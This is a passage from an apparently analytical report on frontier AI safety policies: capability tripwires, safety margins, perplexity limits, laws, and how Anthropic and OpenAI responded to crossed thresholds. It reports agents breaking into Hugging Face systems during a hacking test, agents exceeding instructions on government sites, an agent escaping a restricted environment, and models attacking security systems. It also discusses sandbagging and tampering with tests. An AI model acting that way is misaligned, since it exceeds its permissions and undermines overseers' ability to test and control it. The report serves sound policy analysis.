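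Industry totals can also suggest acceleration when no individual company's growth is speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of several leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, overall growth rose towards Anthropic's rate, which would happen even if neither company's growth was speeding up.

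### The limits of benchmarks

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. Models could therefore be improving twice as fast at these tasks but more slowly at choosing a research question or running a long project. METR considers the link between its index and broader real-world ability uncertain.

METR's August figures showed no clear change in the pace of public work on algorithms, so work outside the companies provides little evidence that AI research is accelerating generally. But companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret.

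METR also notes that models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's tests. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. A test that nearly every model passes can hide further acceleration, so the error could be an underestimate or an overestimate.

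### Would the acceleration feed itself?

The most alarming forecasts assume the process will compound, with faster researchers building better models that speed the researchers up further. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and got a similar result. In Todd's projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

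Whether the feedback between AI progress and AI research could sustain itself depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed this question in July 2026, drawing on a new economic model of the feedback.

The balance between faster research and the growing work each advance requires can be close. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each doubling of AI's capability makes researchers 1.5 times as fast, while the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much work. Each doubling then takes 1.3 / 1.5, or about 87%, of the time the last one took, and progress keeps speeding up.

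Now suppose that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the supply is fixed. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, researchers who work 1.5 times as fast make discoveries only √1.5, or about 1.22, times as fast. Each doubling then takes 1.3 / √1.5, or about 106%, as long as the last one. The same improvement in AI now leads to gradually slower progress. A growing supply of computing power could reverse this again, as could AI systems that get more out of each experiment.

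Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed on this question. Kokotajlo expects better systems to find ways around a shortage of computing power and data, while Erdil doubts that they could do so for long. METR's assessment supports Kokotajlo's view for the near future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

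## How do safety policies turn a capability gain into a tripwire?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of many that AI companies have written into their safety policies. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. It becomes a *tripwire* when the company also chooses a test to detect that level and an action to take when a model reaches it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the basic promise that if a model has a certain ability, the company will have certain protections in place, and will delay the model until it does if necessary.

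Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI by Williams and Freund.

### Choosing a threat and a threshold

Karnofsky suggests five criteria for a good tripwire. There must be a plausible account of how a model with the capability would cause harm, and the possible damage must be very large, such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. The protections against that harm must be hard to put in place, because a company can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems plausible, without promising them in advance. The capability must be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test, and it must be one that could arrive fairly soon.

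The damage also has to stay large after people respond to the first incidents. A model that was very good at fraud might fail this criterion, because banks would invest in better fraud detection.

Four of Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, finding valuable security flaws much faster, making professional persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research. The other two are helping moderately well-funded states with their weapons and hacking programmes. Karnofsky left out some dangerous abilities because an ability on the list would probably give warning of them. Automating AI research, for example, stands in for automating research in many other fields.

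OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses similar criteria to decide which risks to track. In the April 2025 version, the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar criteria can still produce different lists. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in that version, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

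The wording of a threshold matters as much as the choice of threat. In 2024, Google's threshold for biology referred to "significantly enabling a non-expert", and OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance". Karnofsky thought such phrases were good enough as long as models failed easy tests, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about weapons is below the threshold however it is read. Once models pass the easy tests, people can argue about what "significantly" means.

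Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is more precise about new kinds of weapon. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few hundred specialists. Footnotes define the team (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes), the comparison (the best AI models of 2023) and the harm (at least as bad as COVID-19). A tester could design a trial from these details. But the threshold for known weapons still depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Active Site's laboratory trial could not rule out that AI doubled novices' odds of success, and the policy gives no figure for deciding whether a doubling would count.

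### A cheaper test that warns first

Karnofsky proposes pairing each threshold with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biology, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause real harm, but no harder practical test could show this, so the company should assume the danger is real.

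Limit evals are too slow to run on every model. Even the Active Site trial, which was easier than the one Karnofsky describes, took more than a year. Testers can instead test for something a model would have to do to pass the limit eval. A model that fails this quicker test would almost certainly fail the limit eval too, so only models that pass it need a closer look.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these preliminary abilities *precursory capabilities*. It proposes sorting them into zones by how close they are to the dangerous ability, and having companies report them to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests find them. In hacking, finding a flaw is a precursor to exploiting it, and Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws shortly before Mythos Preview could both find and exploit them.

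A low score on a precursor is reliably reassuring only if the dangerous ability is impossible without that precursor, as with the bottlenecks on Cremer and Whittlestone's maps.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *early warning evaluations* to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability. Each evaluation has an *alert threshold*, a score at which a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. The right threshold therefore depends on the testing schedule. A score that is acceptable when the next test is a month away may be too high when it is a year away.

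OpenAI first runs quick automated tests, with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, then slower investigations such as trials with experts. Anthropic adopted a similar approach in October 2024. Its first policy would have required stronger protections for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The new version made this ability a checkpoint for more testing, because Anthropic concluded that the levels of ability it first had in mind did not justify the stronger protections.

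### How likely must the danger be?

A test rarely proves that a model is dangerous, so the company has to choose how probable the danger must be before it acts. Let *p* be that probability, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real danger. Acting wastes F if the model is harmless, for an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pM. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means

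p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs the company $5 billion in delay and a missed catastrophe costs $100 billion. Because a miss costs 20 times as much, the company should act once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Just above that threshold, about 20 out of 21 alarms would be false, but acting would still be the right choice.

This assumes the action prevents all of the damage. If it prevents only half, the company should count only half of M, and the alarm point rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

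Cheaper responses should have lower alarm points. The table assumes, for simplicity, that each response would prevent the same harm:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm, as a share of the cost of a miss | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed tests | 1/500 | 0.2% |
| Strong safeguards | 1/20 | 4.8% |
| Halting development | 1/3 | 25% |

A single threshold for all three would come too late for the tests or too early for the halt. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy, saying it may make sense to add thresholds for automated research that are earlier or easier to measure and have less demanding requirements.

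The alarm point also depends on whose losses the company counts. It pays most of the cost of a delay, but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. If the company expected to bear only $10 billion of the $100 billion in damage and acted in its own interest, it would wait until the probability reached 5 / (5 + 10), or 33%. This is one reason not to leave the decision entirely to developers, even if their scientists estimate the probability honestly.

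### How large must the safety margin be?

A *safety margin* is the distance between the score that sets off an alarm and the level considered dangerous. It has to be large enough that a model just below the alarm today cannot have a successor above the dangerous level before the next test. As a formula,

margin = pace of progress × (time between tests + time needed to respond) + measurement error

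If the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index keeps rising by 14 points a year, a company that tests every six months needs a margin of at least 7 points. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's main estimate for Anthropic, the company needs about 13 points.

The company also needs time to install safeguards, here assumed to take three months. Measurement error matters too. When Epoch AI gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 145, its 90% confidence interval extended almost 3 points higher. The middle column below uses a newer estimate of the pace, which Epoch AI put at 16.6 points a year:

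| Margin needed, in index points | 14 points a year | 16.6 points a year | 26.6 points a year (1.9 × 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests | 7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| With three months to install safeguards | 10.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| With 3 points for measurement error | 13.5 | 15.5 | 23 |

A margin of 23 points is almost the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An alarm set that early would often go off falsely, so when progress is fast, more frequent tests are usually better than a very large margin. At the faster pace, testing every three months instead of every six cuts the first figure from 13.3 to 6.7.

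A company cannot safely assume that the pace will stay the same. According to Epoch AI, an earlier acceleration of 90% began in April 2024. A margin based on the trend before then would soon have been about half as large as it needed to be.

Preparation time is also easy to underestimate. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares a plan to stop just before models become dangerous with driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

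The calculation is only as reliable as the link between the index and the danger. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks, so it alone would have used up a six-month margin based on that trend. A margin for one field should therefore also allow for jumps as large as those already seen there.

### How Anthropic's tripwires changed

Anthropic's first policy measured its safety margin in effective compute. The company was to test its models after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. The tests also had to be strict enough that a model that passed should still be safe with six times as much effective compute.

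In the policy's later example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months, and a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months. The buffer would have left the company about two months to respond after a test, or about one month if progress were twice as fast.

Anthropic could not show that the buffer worked. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists where the company fell short in the first year. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the danger was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

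In October 2024, it dropped the fixed buffer and extended the three-month interval to six months to give teams time for better tests. It also replaced tests named in advance with a required argument that each model was far enough below the threshold. This let testers use better methods as they appeared, but made it harder for outsiders to predict which result would count as a warning.

| Version | How Anthropic judges whether a model is near a threshold | What happens if protections are not ready |
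|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests named in advance, with a sixfold buffer | Pause |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold | Pause, with an exception if competitors lack equivalent protections |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Reports every three to six months, and extra analyses of much more capable models | Delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |

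Anthropic's early policies grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, including the ASL-3 protections it activated for Claude Opus 4. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, kept the ASL-3 protections but stopped listing controls for future levels, an approach Anthropic had come to consider too rigid. At higher thresholds, a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely.

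Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard alone. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model's weights. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund think that this problem is real and that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a very expensive upgrade or a pause. In November 2026, nine months after removing the pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold. This fits the argument, though one case cannot prove it.

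But a tripwire is useful only if it leads to action. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, because a report that admits the risk will attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

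OpenAI's two capability levels require safeguards at different stages. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. The earlier requirement matters because once a powerful model is running inside the company's network, thieves, employees or the model itself could do damage before any release.

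A company can also act before its tests are conclusive. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). This avoids a long argument over each test, but it means applying safeguards to some models that do not need them.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind responds with a plan that may include further evaluation or stronger protections. This preparation starts before the model reaches what Google calls a *critical capability level*, the dangerous level at which the company says the stronger protections are needed.

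OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some protections depend on what competitors do. If a company can ignore a tripwire because a competitor has already crossed it, the tripwire protects least when competition is strongest.

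### One field or general ability?

Most of these tripwires cover a single field, so a company knows which protection to strengthen when one is triggered. But they can miss a danger that nobody listed, as Anthropic's policy did with hacking. A trigger based on general ability could catch an unlisted danger, though it would not show what to protect against.

For years, the usual general trigger was the amount of computation used in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws relying on the scale of pretraining could become less effective as companies found other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

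On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another general measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

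OpenAI published its own figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists. The last column converts them into the typical probability that a model gives to the right next token, assuming natural logarithms and an average over tokens:

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
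| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Perplexity has three advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which leaves time to prepare. Unlike a limit on computation, it also reflects gains from more efficient training. And it does not max out the way benchmark scores do at 100%, although nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could achieve.

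The main weakness is that perplexity does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is more than 18 months of progress at 14 points a year, and a perplexity limit would have missed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

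Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the perplexity of its pretrained base model. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have slowed progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that this figure would apply exactly to the leading closed models, especially if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later training.

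In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own problems in controlling a model's behaviour. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

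Companies could also manipulate perplexity. An extremely capable model could have infinite perplexity if it never wrote the letter Z, because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. Figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. Ivanov found much the same trend with web pages as with code, which is evidence against some critics' suggestion that OpenAI's figures might mostly reflect heavier training on code.

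You can't tell from a model's perplexity which abilities it has, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that abilities are much harder to predict than perplexity. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) prefer other ways to slow development but still think such a limit would do some good. A concrete number is harder to dispute than a written case that a model is safe.

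OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, included the idea in a wider proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Perplexity would be one of several tests. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to go beyond it. Without these, the proposed tests do not amount to a tripwire.

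The evidence favours using general measures to decide when to test, and field-specific ones to decide what to do. A sharp fall in perplexity would be a good reason to test hacking and biology capabilities ahead of schedule, but a small change would not justify skipping those tests.

### How a tripwire can fail

Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the maximum score on a benchmark within one to three years. If a company writes a particular benchmark into its policy, nearly every new model may soon trigger the policy, and the result will no longer distinguish one model from another. Leaving the choice of test open lets the company replace a saturated benchmark, but also lets it choose an easier one.

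The opposite problem arises when testers put too little effort into *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Criminals may try a model thousands of times, add software tools or train it further, so a tester who asks each question once will underestimate what they can do with it. Anthropic's first policy called for testers to use 1% as much computation on elicitation as the company had used to train the model. The company later replaced this with a requirement to match the effort expected from real attackers. The newer rule is closer to the actual threat but harder to check.

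A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In the invented biology exam, which 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones could pass, a fail lowered a 10% estimate of danger to 1.4%. But if half of the dangerous models fail on purpose, and no harmless ones do, a fail raises the estimate to about 13%, so it no longer provides any reassurance.

Anthropic says in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, the company recommends considering whether AI has tampered with the evidence. Testers can rely less on formal tests by also checking what a model does during training and in everyday use.

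Even a sound test works only if someone is willing to act on the result. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its Risk Reports. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has redacted too much for readers to judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for one. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

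Outside reviewers would still have to rely on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its earlier threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would have no firm standard to apply and would face strong pressure to approve.

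*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside assessment by Stelling, Murray and colleagues from December 2025, scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or the level of capability at which they would stop development.

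The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their wider safety practices. Anthropic received the best overall grade. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it used a broader range of tests and worked with more outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. A company's tripwire applies only to its own models, so even a well-designed one doesn't protect against a dangerous model from another company.

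### What the law requires

California was the first American state to turn these voluntary policies into a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

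The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and change them if it publishes its reasons, so the state can punish a developer for ignoring its own framework but not for writing a weak one.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union asks for something closer to a full tripwire. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice. Under the code, a developer defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and estimates when the model will reach the next level. The developer must also leave a safety margin, run lighter tests at set points during development, and in most cases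 bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies have responded by keeping compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the risk is that a model could get around human oversight. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is easier to withdraw, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

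## What have developers done when a threshold was crossed?

Anthropic acted on its biological threshold in May 2025. OpenAI later designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, and Anthropic then declared its automated-research threshold met in November 2026.

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, hacking | Anthropic, automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
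| What the policy prescribed | Stronger protections, or a pause if they were not ready | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Plans for monitoring and security, with no general duty to stop |
| First new measures | The same day | 25 days earlier | 20 days later, presented as voluntary |
| Was the model in use? | Not by the public until that day | Only inside OpenAI, which released it two days later | Yes, the models speeding up the research were already at work |

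### Biology: protections ready in advance

Anthropic followed its policy closely on biology. It had begun building the ASL-3 protections before any model needed them, so it could activate them when it released Claude Opus 4 and never had to consider a pause.

A company can install protections on time and still not know how well they work. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. It built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' results from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. By then it had relied on ASL-3 protections for more than 16 months.

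### OpenAI's pauses

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards for a dangerous model. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical. It did so partly because of an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

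| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the break-in, began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models |
| 7 August | Said Astra might be Critical and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
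| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 25 September | Announced another pause, after more incidents |

Astra had no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical at the time. For models below that level, the framework required safeguards only before release. OpenAI later wrote that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that its research systems lacked them. The company had set its threshold for requiring safeguards during development so high that it did not apply in this case.

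OpenAI has since lowered that threshold in practice. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates only as High. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. Automated systems check for unauthorised behaviour and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also cut off more of its research systems from the internet and from one another.

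Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely. A company with a fixed supply would have about 83% of it left to run the models (1 / 1.2). That is a substantial loss for a company in a close race, but a much smaller one than a long halt would cause.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker could make eight independent attempts, at least one would get past the model about half the time (1 − 0.915⁸). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and can act against accounts, so this is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed. But the calculation shows why the company did not rely on refusals alone and at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities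 to a small group of testers.

In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Sol did so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the framework's revision to both the break-in and Astra nearing the Critical level. OpenAI said it needed something broader than the existing framework, but its August announcement gave no date for a new version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

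In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The pause had nothing to do with a new capability threshold. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

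The Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped evaluations and tool use by its newest models as well as training, while ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. On 20 September, an agent in a restricted test environment had reached an outside chatbot. The new monitoring system did not prevent this, but it raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run involved.

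The Critical threshold led OpenAI to act early. But OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after first saying the model might be Critical, and accidents caused the company's broadest pauses.

### Anthropic's plans for automated research

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is about the pace of progress, so reaching it did not single out one model to hold back.

According to Zinner, Anthropic planned at this point to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". The aim is to prevent AI from doing so much of the research that no group of people can understand or control it. The company also planned security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports open to outside review.

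Anthropic also planned to test its safeguards better than paid outsiders could. It said it had done this for its biological filters a month before it declared the threshold met. The other plans are harder to check because most describe ongoing work with no clear end point.

Anthropic makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Crossing the threshold therefore did not require Anthropic to meet the standard it thinks every developer should meet.

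Anthropic made the announcement in an amended prospectus nine days before its shares began trading, saying it was "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Was the November pause a response?

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

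In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards laws he wants. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay. He wanted to hold the company to a higher standard and use the extra time for security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). A company would not describe a duty under its own policy in these terms. The pause came 20 days after the threshold announcement, but Amodei did not present it as a consequence.

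One measure does address the danger behind the threshold. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

A 14-day wait is short compared with the one Amodei proposes for the industry, which would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days and needs each one to begin improving the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 16%, while a 90-day wait would double it, enough to cancel the twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. In practice, other research would continue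 during the wait, so both effects would be smaller.

The six-week delay is also short compared with the uncertainty in measuring progress. At 26.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 1.9 times the industry's earlier pace, six weeks of progress amounts to about 3 points, roughly the measurement error on one model's score. The delay's effect will depend mostly on how Anthropic uses it. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic can extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the middle of that month.

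### The critics

Much of the criticism came before the pause. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

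The same day, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) called the pursuit of this technology "breakneck". That summer, the institute had given Anthropic the best overall grade for safety practices. A company can be more careful than its competitors and still not careful enough, so the two judgements are compatible.

The charge about weakened pledges has a clear basis, since Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026), a report on the researcher Jacob Coxon, also notes the change. Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build self-improving systems.

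The November pause answers part of this criticism, because Anthropic slowed down without being forced to. But its policy does not require it to stay paused until it meets a stated standard. Anthropic judges whether its own progress on safety is good enough, so outsiders cannot say in advance what would lead it to resume.

### Would it help if one company stopped?

Amodei replies that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a careful leading company can raise standards elsewhere, because employees and customers who choose it for its safety practices put pressure on its competitors. But he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

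Invented figures show what the argument depends on. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three less careful ones have a 5% chance each. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 16.0%. The result of the careful company stopping depends on how the others respond:

| After the careful company stops | Risk from each other company | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
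| The others carry on as before | 5% | 14.3% |
| The others become less careful | 6% | 16.9% |
| The others slow down too | 4% | 11.5% |

Stopping makes things worse only if it raises the risk from each of the other companies above about 5.6%. This could happen if those companies lost a good example to follow or gained the careful company's customers and staff. The risk could also fall sharply if the pause reduced the pressure to race. Amodei's argument is therefore plausible, but it depends on a prediction about competitors that nobody has tested properly. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and every other leading company could use a version of it.

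The events of 30 November offer a little evidence against the gloomier prediction. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours after Amodei's essay and said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. The companies may have decided independently, but OpenAI at least did not use the announcement to promise faster progress. Investors did not punish Anthropic either, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

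But a short delay is much easier to match than an indefinite halt. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. A company that stopped for a year could lose its lead.

### Moving the decision to government

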